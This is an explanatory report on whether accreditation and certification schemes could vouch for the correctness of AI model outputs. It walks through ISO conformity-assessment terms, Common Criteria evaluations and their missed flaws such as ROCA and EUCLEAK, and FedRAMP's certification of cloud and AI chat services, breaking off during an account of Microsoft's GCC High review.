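# Could accreditation schemes certify that AI model outputs are correct?

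## What do certification and accreditation vouch for?

Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product, service or organisation meets a stated requirement. Buyers and governments rely on such statements when they cannot check for themselves. A shopper cannot test the insulation in a kettle, and a ministry that rents computing capacity from a cloud company can rarely inspect the company's data centres. Accreditation is a formal finding that a laboratory or certification body is competent to test or certify, though many people use the word as a synonym for certification. Accreditation does not by itself show that a particular kettle is safe.

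Certification and accreditation are both meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, based on evidence that others can examine. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT, the British government's department for science and technology, counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1.01 billion for 2024. Independent firms that assess other companies' systems made up a relatively small part of it.

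### The chain from standard to certificate

The chain starts with a standard, a document that sets out requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of them, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that advertises a certificate "from ISO" has misdescribed what it holds. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". An assessor can therefore find that a product meets the written requirements, but the certificate does not cover expectations that nobody wrote down, however obvious they may seem to the buyer.

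The terms for an assessment depend on who does the checking. A maker that checks its own product is the first party, and its statement is a "declaration". A consultant whom the maker hires and controls also counts as the first party. A purchaser, or a government procurement office acting for purchasers, is the second party, because it has an interest in using the product. Only a third party, which is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product, can issue what ISO calls a certification.

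The assessor then gathers evidence by selecting samples and testing, inspecting or auditing them. In the ISO vocabulary, testing means determining a characteristic by a set procedure, with a result in units (such as milliamperes of leakage current from the kettle) or as a comparison with "agreed references". Someone reviews whether the evidence is adequate and then decides whether the product has met the requirement. If it has, the certification body issues the certificate. According to a note in SIST's text, this assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

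Every certificate also has a scope, which states the version, uses and conditions it covers. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), the standard for product certifiers, requires the scope to identify the product, the certification scheme and the standards applied, including their publication dates. A scheme is the set of rules that specifies what to assess, the requirements and the method. Schemes differ widely in how long the checking continues. Under some, the assessor tests the product, audits the supplier's quality system and then keeps taking samples from the factory and the open market. Others require an initial test and periodic retests. Some stop at type testing, where the assessor examines specimens that represent the whole design. Two certificates that look alike may therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence.

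The last link in the chain is accreditation, which checks the bodies that do the checking. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American standards institute ANSI, gives the full ISO definition, which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Accreditation bodies look closely at how the work is done. *Demystifying Accreditation and Certification*, from the Australian accreditation body NATA, lists technical methods, staff qualifications, equipment calibration and the traceability of measurements among the things its assessors examine. Each kind of body in the chain has its own standard, and *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists the standards for most of them.

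| Body | What it does | Standard it works to |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Tests samples and reports results | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Product certification body | Certifies products, processes and services | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification body | Audits and certifies how an organisation runs | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the laboratories and certification bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

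The edition of ISO/IEC 17065 in use for most of 2026 dates from 2012. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a German publication of the final draft of the next edition, was open for public comment until 28 October.

Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no higher authority above them. Natalia Larrimer describes the evaluation as a rigorous on-site check against ISO/IEC 17011. An accreditation body is recognized only for specific capabilities, such as accrediting certifiers of quality systems. The association that runs this system, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), began full operations on 1 January, replacing one international association for laboratories and another for certification. Under its mutual recognition arrangement, a regulator in one country can accept a test report or certificate from another country without repeating the work.

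A recent case from AI shows how standards, certification and accreditation connect. ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. BSI, a British certification body, audits companies against it and issues certificates. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, a press release from BSI, reports that the national accreditation bodies of the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have both accredited BSI for this work. In the release, BSI warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers of AI audits. BSI has a commercial interest in that warning, and ISO takes the milder view that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certification body without it may still be reputable. A buyer who uses an unaccredited body does not get independent confirmation of its competence.

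Little of this chain examines the product itself. The accreditation body judges the laboratory's methods, and other accreditation bodies judge that body, but the verdict on the kettle depends on the original requirement and the tests against it. Accreditation can make an assessor more careful, but it can't fix a weak or irrelevant requirement.

### Organisation, product and outcome

A certificate's value to a buyer depends heavily on whether it covers how an organisation works, what a product contains, or how good the outputs are.

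Certificates about organisations (process certificates) are the easiest to misread. The best known are based on ISO 9001, a standard for quality management. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the text of the standard for management-system certifiers, such a certificate demonstrates that the organisation's management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies, said that ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products". Under that statement, the certificate should give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply what customers and the law require, but it does not ensure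 that every item will conform or mark the product as superior. IAF's *Expected outcomes of management systems certification* (2019) announced a replacement for the joint statement, covering management-system certificates more generally.

A food company can hold a certificate to ISO 22000, a standard for food safety management, and still have to recall a product. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* lists recalls first among the things the certificate does not rule out, and adds that the food itself is not certified. Good management is some evidence that the food is safe, and a cautious buyer is right to take it into account, but the evidence is indirect and can be obtained without testing the food.

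A product certificate concerns a product's materials, design and built-in functions. ISO counts software as a product and gives a computer program and a dictionary as examples. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products, issues certificates of this kind. FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services, only partly fits this category, because some of the security measures it covers are features of the service and others are practices of the company that runs it.

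Outcome certificates concern results. Safety integrity levels, which grade how likely a protective function is to work when needed, come close to this kind. So does accreditation under Britain's Online Safety Act, which lets the regulator Ofcom require certain online services to use "accredited" technology for finding terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. To be accredited, the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy in detection. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a report that Ofcom commissioned, makes clear that people use the word "accreditation" both for assessing products and for assessing assessors. The Act uses it for what is called certification above. The choice of word matters less than the requirement, which concerns how often the technology gets the answer right.

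The ISO vocabulary does not rule out certificates of this kind. It lists data and claims, along with products and people, among the things an assessor can assess. It defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness", which can apply to events that have already occurred and results already obtained. Validation is "confirmation of plausibility" for a specific intended use, and can apply to claims about the future. An assessor could therefore verify a company's report that its AI model answered 940 of 1,000 test questions correctly in March. The company might also claim that the model will do equally well for next year's customers, which is usually the claim customers care about. Validation, as ISO defines it, would confirm only that this second claim is plausible.

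### Why intact data can still be wrong

The best-known certificates in computing concern information security, which specialists commonly divide into three properties. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means nobody has altered or destroyed the data without permission. Availability means people with permission can access the data when they need it.

Integrity does not guarantee that data is true, although the word suggests this more than "confidentiality" or "availability" does. For example, a hospital pharmacist might look up the maximum daily dose of a drug in a cloud service. The right figure is 5 milligrams, but an editor at the company typed 50 when writing the entry. The service checks the pharmacist's password, encrypts the reply and returns it within a second. Software at both ends computes a short fingerprint of the message, and the fingerprints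 match, so nobody has changed the message on the way. The service has maintained confidentiality, integrity and availability while returning a dose that is ten times too high.

The fingerprint check compares the message with an earlier copy of the same message. Finding the error would require comparing the message with something outside the system, in this case the pharmacology, which takes different training from testing encryption. An AI model that composes its answers on request can produce a false sentence without any mistyped entry, while the system is working normally and every security control is in order.

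### Terms for judging answers

An output is correct if it agrees with a stated standard for what the output should be. This definition is similar to ISO's definition of a requirement. Without a stated standard, an assessor has nothing to compare the output with. The reference answer is the answer treated as right for grading, and the grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the output is correct. Either can be wrong. If the reference answer for the drug were 50 milligrams, even a perfectly consistent grader would mark the dangerous reply as correct and the safe one as wrong.

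A system is truthful if it asserts only what is true, so it can remain truthful by declining to answer. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 90 right, while another answers 60 correctly and declines the other 40. Only the second is perfectly truthful on this test, but the first gave more correct answers. Which system a buyer should prefer depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer.

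Reliability is the probability that a system gives correct outputs over a stated kind and period of use. Engineers describe the kind of use with a use profile, which is the mix of requests a system receives in service and how often each occurs. Suppose 60% of callers to a tax helpline ask about deadlines, 30% about deductions and 10% about foreign income, and the system answers these correctly 99%, 95% and 70% of the time. Weighting each success rate by its frequency gives 94.9% correct overall. If the mix shifts to 20%, 30% and 50%, the same system is correct 83.3% of the time. Reliability also depends on the period of use. At 94.9% per answer, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance that ten answers are all correct is only about 59%.

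Questions to a tax helpline are at least limited to one subject. A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that accepts open-ended requests on almost any subject, and its makers cannot list in advance everything people will ask of it.

Could an accredited assessor certify that such a model's outputs are correct, as assessors now certify that a product is secure or that a protective device will work when needed? If so, which uses would the certificate cover, whose reference answers would the assessor compare the outputs with, and how much evidence would the assessor need?

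## How does Common Criteria test a product, and what have its certificates missed?

ISO and IEC publish Common Criteria as ISO/IEC 15408. Agencies in Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it to replace their separate national criteria, according to Syntegra's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation User Guide* (1999). In *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues counted 5,394 products that had passed by November 2023, most of them after evaluations that cost hundreds of thousands of euros. Some of these products later turned out to have serious flaws, occasionally in the functions that the assessors had examined.

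### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British certification body of the same name) certified a family of Infineon smart-card chips. Its report, BSI (2026), describes each stage of the evaluation.

The vendor first decides what the assessor will examine, which Common Criteria calls the target of evaluation. Infineon's target consisted of the chip hardware, its firmware, several optional software libraries and the user manuals. It left out the operating system and applications that a card maker later loads onto the chip, so the chip's certificate does not extend to a bank card that contains it.

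The vendor then writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the security functions it provides, the assumptions about its surroundings and the checks the laboratory will carry out. Infineon kept the full version confidential and published a shortened one.

A vendor can write its security target from scratch or base it on a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole class of products. Ideally customers write the profile, so that every vendor has to meet the same needs. Infineon followed a 2014 profile for security chips. But profiles are optional, and *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* found an average conformance rate of only 14%. Without a common profile, one database may be certified for controlling access and another for protecting stored data, which makes the two hard to compare.

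The security target contains two kinds of requirement. Functional requirements describe what the product must do. For example, one quoted by Kaluvuri and colleagues says that the product must be able to link each event in its log to the user who caused it. Assurance requirements describe what the evaluator must do to check such claims. Another they quote says that the evaluator must try to break into the product through weaknesses already identified, and confirm that it withstands an attacker of "Basic" ability.

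Infineon's assumptions require software developers to handle secret keys properly and card makers to protect the chips until delivery. BSI makes the certificate conditional on these requirements, so a card maker that neglects them cannot rely on the certificate.

The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, repeated some of Infineon's tests and added new ones. Its evaluators also checked security procedures at distribution centres in Singapore, Germany, China and California. They then attacked the chip, partly in Infineon's test environment and partly in their own. No attack succeeded, even at "high" attack potential, a rating that combines an attacker's expertise, resources and motivation.

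The vendor pays for the laboratory's evaluation, but a separate national body monitors the work and decides whether to issue the certificate. Syntegra says the roles are divided to ensure consistency between laboratories. In this case, the German office monitored TÜV's work and issued the certificate on 27 April.

The chip passed at the fifth of seven levels of scrutiny, but under a mutual recognition arrangement, other countries accept the certificate only up to the second. BSI also says it does not guarantee or endorse the product and did not rate the strength of the chip's encryption algorithms.

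### What the levels measure

Common Criteria grades how closely a product is examined, from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1) to EAL7. At EAL1 the evaluator does little more than confirm that a customer who follows the manuals can set the product up securely. By EAL3 the vendor has tested every security function in its specification, and at EAL4 the evaluator also reads a sample of the source code. The highest levels require mathematical proof about the product's specification. They don't require proof that the finished program matches it, as Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) note in *sec-certs*.

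Higher levels require more work from the evaluator, but not more from the product. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, a Johns Hopkins University essay, Shapiro gives a deliberately silly example in which a customer needs software that paints the screen black, and a vendor offers software that has passed EAL4 for very reliably painting it red. The high level gives the customer good reason to believe the vendor's claim, but the software is still no use to them. An EAL therefore means little to anyone who has not read the security target.

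Vulnerability analysis, abbreviated AVA_VAN, is the part of the assurance requirements that covers attackers in more detail. The evaluator looks for weaknesses in the product and tries to exploit them. The analysis is graded from 1 to 5. At level 1 the product must withstand attackers with basic abilities, while at level 5 the evaluator uses the most demanding attacks in the scheme.

In January 2024, a European Union regulation set up EUCC, a certification scheme based on Common Criteria. It has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and normally only a national authority may certify at "high". The Infineon certificate reads "EUCC High with component AVA_VAN.5". A buyer can tell from this roughly how capable an attacker the laboratory imitated, which an EAL does not show directly. The certificate still covers only the attacks that the laboratory knew of and had time to try.

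### Keeping a certificate current

BSI certifies the chip as it was on the day of issue. New attacks may appear even if nobody alters the chip, so the certificate expires after five years. BSI also recommends reassessing the chip about once a year if other evaluations depend on the result. Infineon must monitor the product and report any vulnerabilities it learns of.

A procedure called assurance continuity covers changes to the product itself. For a minor change, the vendor analyses the effect on security and the national body publishes a short maintenance report. After a major change, the laboratory must evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. The April 2026 certificate is a renewal, and the evaluators reused results from 2024.

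Many vendors never use the maintenance procedure. Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22% of certified products were under maintenance, or about 15% when smart cards are excluded. Evaluation at the higher levels can take one to two years, and by then a new version is often on sale. A vendor that finds a flaw in a certified product can fix it and, at least technically, lose the certificate, or keep the certificate and continue selling the flawed version.

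The same study found known vulnerabilities in 25% of the certified databases under maintenance and in 85% of those not under maintenance. Some of the flaws may have been outside the certified configuration, and vendors that pay for maintenance may be more careful, so the gap does not prove that the maintenance procedure works.

Maintenance reports do not always mean that the vendor has repaired a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates to products in which vulnerabilities had come to light after certification. One vendor left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off, which can be a sensible precaution. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were public before it received its certificate. Several vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, but they gave their reasons in an unpublished analysis,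 so customers cannot judge the argument.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certificate. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) warned that the certificate meant the system was "securable", not necessarily secure.

Microsoft had followed the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which is meant to protect a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" from accidental or casual breaches. It excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. It also assumes that administrators are neither careless nor malicious, and that any other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security policy. An ordinary internet connection violates the second assumption.

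Shapiro said that, in practice, these assumptions meant keeping the computer off the internet, not using e-mail, and installing software only from developers you trust completely. He granted that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix-based systems, in which he included Linux, were no better in this respect. But he argued that the requirements were too weak to make a system secure, so extra scrutiny would only give greater confidence that Windows met them. He also dismissed EAL4 as a paperwork review that did not require evaluators to look at the software at all.

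That last charge was wrong, as Jarvis (2004) pointed out in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. EAL4 evaluators had to read a sample of the code, run independent tests and search for vulnerabilities, although they only had to show that the product resisted attackers of low ability. Jarvis blamed readers who overstate what an EAL means and compare products by level alone. He agreed that the profile was inadequate for a computer on the internet, but questioned whether anyone had claimed otherwise.

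Jarvis is right that the documents did not hide their limits, but readers had some excuse for overlooking them because the same profile describes itself as suitable for a "moderate level of risk". In the mailing-list post *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" unfortunate and complained of "grade inflation" among the people who wrote such documents. The sec-certs catalogue entry *Controlled Access Protection Profile, Version 1.d* lists the profile as valid until December 2009.

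The laboratory may have been right that Windows 2000 met every requirement in its security target, but a customer who connected it to the internet was using it in conditions that the certificate excluded.

### Flaws in top-rated chips

Security chips are a harder case for the scheme, because their evaluators do assume a skilled and hostile attacker.

In 2017 researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in an Infineon software library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key has a public half and a secret private half. The library generated keys so poorly that an attacker could calculate the private half from the public one. Certified chips in many products used the library, including those in Estonia's identity cards, which citizens also use to vote online.

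According to Janovsky and colleagues, an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning in June 2017 that named two affected products and the firm that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library, so the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until the start of September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting. The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

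Certified products often contain other certified products, so a flaw in one can affect many others. In their later study, Janovsky and colleagues found about a dozen components that at least 10% of all certified products relied on. The German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a chain of such products every 18 months.

Repeated evaluation did not catch EUCLEAK, a flaw in another part of Infineon's library. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, estimates that it survived for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN levels 4 and 5 and almost 30 rounds of maintenance. It affected the way the chips signed messages with the algorithm ECDSA. To make a signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and combines it with its permanent private key d and a number h computed from the message. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which anyone may see.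 The second comes from the formula

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where N is a public number and "mod N" means taking the remainder after division by N. An attacker who learns a single k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

In an example with small numbers (real ones have about 77 digits), N is 23, the private key is 7, k is 5, h is 10 and r is 3. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 23, and the formula gives s = 20. An attacker who knows k computes 5 × 20 − 10 = 90, which leaves remainder 21. Multiplying 21 by 8, the inverse of 3, gives 168, which leaves remainder 7, the private key.

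Infineon's chips revealed k because the time they took to calculate k⁻¹ varied slightly with the numbers involved. Roche could measure these differences with a probe that picked up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had tried to disguise k by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too small to protect it.

The attack is difficult to carry out. Roche needed a few minutes of physical access to an opened device, equipment costing at least €10,000 and about a day of computing. He demonstrated it on a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to websites. His company, NinjaLab, says that logging in with an affected key is still safer than logging in without one. However, the laboratories had been testing for attackers with this kind of skill and equipment, and they had the library's source code, which Roche did not.

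The figure of 80 probably overstates how many times evaluators independently looked for the flaw, because the evaluations covered versions of the same library and evaluators may reuse earlier results. An oversight could therefore pass from one certificate to the next. Evaluators also relied on what specialists knew at the time. Roche quotes an earlier research paper that considered this way of calculating k⁻¹ safe because nobody had yet published an attack on it.

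After the disclosure, the German office, BSI, issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software and said that the German identity card was not vulnerable, as heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported. The April 2026 certificate is for a later version of a chip in Roche's list. It covers three versions of the signing library, and two of them have version numbers that also appear in that list (3.03.003 and 3.04.001). BSI's report does not mention EUCLEAK. The manuals for both versions date from November 2025, so Infineon may have dealt with the flaw through instructions to card makers, but a buyer cannot tell from the report whether it did.

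### What the certificates show in bulk

Janovsky and colleagues used the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates to try to find out how often certified products have flaws and whether a higher certification level helps, since neither can be determined from individual failures.

The researchers compared each certificate with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. The catalogue identifies products by vendor, name and version, but certificates do not use the same identifiers. The researchers therefore wrote a program that looked for entries with the same vendor, a compatible version number and a similar name. Two of them checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were right. The program found entries for 684 certificates, and 362 certificates had at least one listed vulnerability.

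The researchers then asked whether products with higher EALs had fewer or milder vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation (rho), which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other, near zero when they have no consistent relation, and 1 when the two rankings are identical.

| Compared with the product's EAL | Rho | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of known vulnerabilities | −0.02 | No detectable relation |
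| Average severity of those vulnerabilities | −0.28 | Higher levels go with somewhat milder flaws |

The first result is weaker evidence against the levels than it looks. It covers 2,927 certificates, over four times as many as the program matched to the catalogue, so products without a match must have counted as having no vulnerabilities. That many zeros could easily mask a real relation.

The link with severity is statistically significant but modest. A rho of −0.28 means that the EAL accounts for about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. Janovsky and colleagues found similar links for several individual assurance requirements, including test coverage, independent testing and vulnerability analysis. Evaluators who look harder may catch the worst mistakes, or vendors willing to pay for a higher level may write better software to begin with. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

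The researchers left smart cards out of these comparisons. The industry rarely reports its flaws to the public catalogue, which listed only two distinct vulnerabilities for certified cards, one of them ROCA. Smart cards make up 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to Janovsky and colleagues, so excluding them removes much of the upper end of the scale. The correlations therefore don't cover the chips that receive the closest scrutiny, including those affected by EUCLEAK.

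Some of the matched vulnerabilities may also be in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined. The researchers counted vulnerabilities in the whole product, as they believe most customers would. They cite a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a device to its local network, though that is one of the most likely ways to attack a camera.

The study covered only certified products, so it cannot show whether they are safer than uncertified ones. The most common types of flaw were similar to those in open-source software, but that is little help in estimating how many flaws remain. A buyer can reasonably take a higher EAL as weak evidence that a product's flaws are less severe, but not that there are fewer of them.

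### What the method needs before it can start

Evaluators cannot begin until someone has written down which functions the product should perform and which threats it should withstand. With the list of functions, a laboratory can say that it has tested all of them, as TÜV did for the Infineon chip. The laboratory uses the list of threats to decide which attacks to try and when it has tried enough. The profile behind the Windows certificate had no explicit list of threats, so readers had to work out from its assumptions which attackers it left out.

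Such lists are practical for a security chip because it does few things. It stores keys, encrypts data, signs messages and generates random numbers. Roche notes that manufacturers keep these chips simple so that there is less to attack and audit. Before an assessor could start work on a general-purpose model, its maker would need an equivalent document stating which kinds of request the model should handle, what counts as a correct answer to each, and which confusing or hostile inputs it should withstand.

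## What does a FedRAMP certification say about a cloud service?

Common Criteria suits a chip, which changes little after it leaves the factory, but a cloud service runs on its maker's computers, and the maker may change it every week. The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for such services in 2011. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Since August 2025 it has given priority to AI chat services, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity now hold FedRAMP certificates in some form.

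### The steps to approval

The process starts with a catalogue of security controls that NIST, the US standards institute, publishes as Special Publication 800-53. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can log in, keeping records of changes or training staff. Unlike Common Criteria, FedRAMP sets the same list of controls for every company at a given level. The number of controls depends on how much harm a breach could do. *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, puts the number at a little over 320 for services of medium sensitivity and more than 400 for the most sensitive.

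The cloud company then hires and pays a third-party assessor to check the controls. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation accredits these assessors, and FedRAMP recognises them. Because some firms had obtained accreditation only to sell advice, FedRAMP (2026) announced that assessors must complete at least two assessments every two years to stay recognised.

On the traditional path, a federal agency that wants the service reviews the evidence next. If a senior official accepts the remaining risk, the agency grants an authority to operate (ATO), which lets its staff use the service. FedRAMP then checks the evidence and certifies the service, so the agency may already be using it when FedRAMP's review begins. FedRAMP doesn't grant ATOs or accept risk on the government's behalf.

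The purpose of this process is to let other agencies rely on the same evidence and issue their own ATOs without repeating the assessment. By law, agencies must presume that a certified package is adequate. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a draft of the current rules, forbids them to add security requirements unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". Reuse is common. FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new ATOs of this kind in its 2025 fiscal year, compared with 131 services that completed the traditional process. Reuse saves a great deal of work when the first review is thorough, but agencies that rely on a poor review also inherit its gaps.

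### Monitoring and changes

Unlike the Infineon chip's five-year certificate, Perplexity's FedRAMP certificate has no fixed expiry date, according to its assessor, 360 Advanced (EconoTimes, *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified*, 2026). Instead, the company has to keep producing evidence, including an independent assessment every year.

Between assessments, most companies have scanned their systems once a month for known weaknesses. FedRAMP called monthly scanning "insufficient" in June 2026, after the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ordered agencies to repair the most exposed and exploitable weaknesses first. New rules for finding and repairing weaknesses become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Companies that still do not follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certificates.

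Some companies have failed a much simpler check, which is whether they answer messages from FedRAMP. In 2025 many companies missed an urgent security message because they had neglected their inboxes, so FedRAMP now sends a test message every quarter. In July 2026 the providers of 652 services replied, but the providers of 10 others did not, even after FedRAMP had sent several reminders and asked their government customers to help. FedRAMP published their names and threatened to revoke their certificates within two weeks. This is a modest success for continuous monitoring, since a one-off assessment would not have revealed that these providers were not reading their messages.

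Companies used to need approval before making a significant change to a service. In 2023 the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, complained that getting an answer took 4 to 12 months. The wait delayed new features and could also delay security improvements. Under the newer rules, a company can notify its government customers of a change without waiting for permission. This lets companies update their services sooner, but gives agencies less opportunity to object before a change takes effect.

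### The redesign of 2025 and 2026

In October 2024 the last stage of FedRAMP certification could take more than a year. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and only a little over 350 had completed the process since the programme began. By December FedRAMP had made clearing the backlog its main task. According to FedRAMP, its board let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed to weigh the risks, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk".

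Early in 2025, after the White House had ordered changes, FedRAMP began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, according to its *Updating to 2026 Rules*. The redesign is built around Key Security Indicators, which summarise a company's security capabilities under headings such as restricting network traffic, logging changes and replacing passwords with safer methods. Under 20x, a company sets up programs that repeatedly check its live network settings, whereas under the old process it might have described them in a paragraph and attached a screenshot. At the middle level, companies must check each indicator by at least two automated methods.

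Companies must also supply much of the evidence in JSON, a text format that an agency's software can process automatically. FedRAMP (2026) requires a company's application package to show the state of the service within the previous seven days. Evidence this recent is a clear improvement on a document that may be out of date before anyone reads it. But the company designs its own checks, and a check that tests for the wrong thing will keep passing.

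Assessors are supposed to catch such mistakes. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires them to confirm that each security measure matches its description and has the intended effect. They must examine the measure itself, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not only documents or screenshots. But on the new path, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the company, which includes them in its package. How deeply they should test is less settled. FedRAMP's (2026) summary of a pilot that ran from November 2025 to March 2026 reported that assessors were unclear about the "necessary depth and coverage of testing".

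FedRAMP opened 20x to companies generally in the summer of 2026. According to its *Propelling Change* (2026), it will stop accepting new applications under the older process, Rev5, on 11 June 2027. FedRAMP also renamed its authorizations "FedRAMP Certifications", because people confused the old term with an agency's authority to operate, and replaced the former levels with four classes.

| Class | Replaces | Intended use |
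|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Trials by agencies, before the company moves to a higher class |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use |
| C | Moderate | Services used across a whole agency |
| D | High | Services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives |

Companies can enter Class A with a recent SOC 2 Type II report, which comes from a widely used audit of a company's security practices. A check by a FedRAMP assessor is optional. FedRAMP has acknowledged concerns about the quality of SOC 2 audits, but it intends Class A only for low-stakes trials.

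FedRAMP's guide for companies says that the classes indicate the depth of information in the package, not the "security level" of the product. Its preview text for the 2026 rules goes further and says that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is". Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, instead says that the classes represent "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service". A higher class requires the company to disclose more and report more often, which may well have the indirect benefit of making it more careful.

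### What the fast track asks of AI chat services

In August 2025 a council of the government's chief information officers urged FedRAMP to give priority to AI chat services for routine use by federal workers. GSA said that the new process would shorten the wait from months to a few weeks. To qualify, according to the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published, a service had to:

- offer features that large organisations need, including single sign-on (one login for many systems), automatic management of user accounts, access rights that depend on a person's role, and real-time analytics;
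- keep customers' data separate and protected, so that nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission;
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a specific recommendation from the council;
- be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing government contracts;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

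None of the five criteria concerns the accuracy of answers, and neither do the seven Key Security Indicators that the rules require for Class A, which cover matters such as staff training and user accounts. A chat service that gave every pharmacist the wrong dose could satisfy all of them. Congress set up FedRAMP to deal with security, so this is not a flaw in the program. Separate federal rules on buying AI do call for "truth-seeking" models.

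ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by November 2026, ChatGPT held a Class C certificate from the pilot and Google's Gemini for Government held one at Class B. Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web, had become the first company to earn Class C under the full 2026 rules. Nearly 100 other products were in process, including some from Anthropic.

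Perplexity's certification is evidence about the company's security. The assessor did not have to test whether Perplexity's answers were right or whether the citations supported them. Yet in its announcement, the company said it was committed to giving public servants "accurate" AI and called the certification another step in that commitment, which shows how easily a security certification can be presented as evidence of more than security. The answers may be accurate, and the cited sources help users check them.

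### Microsoft's GCC High

Even on security, a FedRAMP certificate can rest on less evidence than buyers assume. Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published an investigation into GCC High based on internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

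Microsoft had an outside firm assess GCC High, and the Justice Department did its own evaluation. The department approved the service in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP's review started that April. The reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show the route data takes between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Without that information, they could not tell whether data travelled part of the way unprotected.

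Microsoft said producing the diagrams for every service in GCC High was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to begin with the e-mail service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption started and stopped. The reviewers supplied a template but never received diagrams with the detail they wanted.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share the information. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, admitted that something was always missing from the drawings but said "there was no standard to draw them to". He may have had a point, because under the 2026 rules assessors are to stop enforcing "ghost rules", requirements that FedRAMP has never written down. But the reviewers had given Microsoft a template, and they said Amazon and Google routinely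 supplied this kind of detail.

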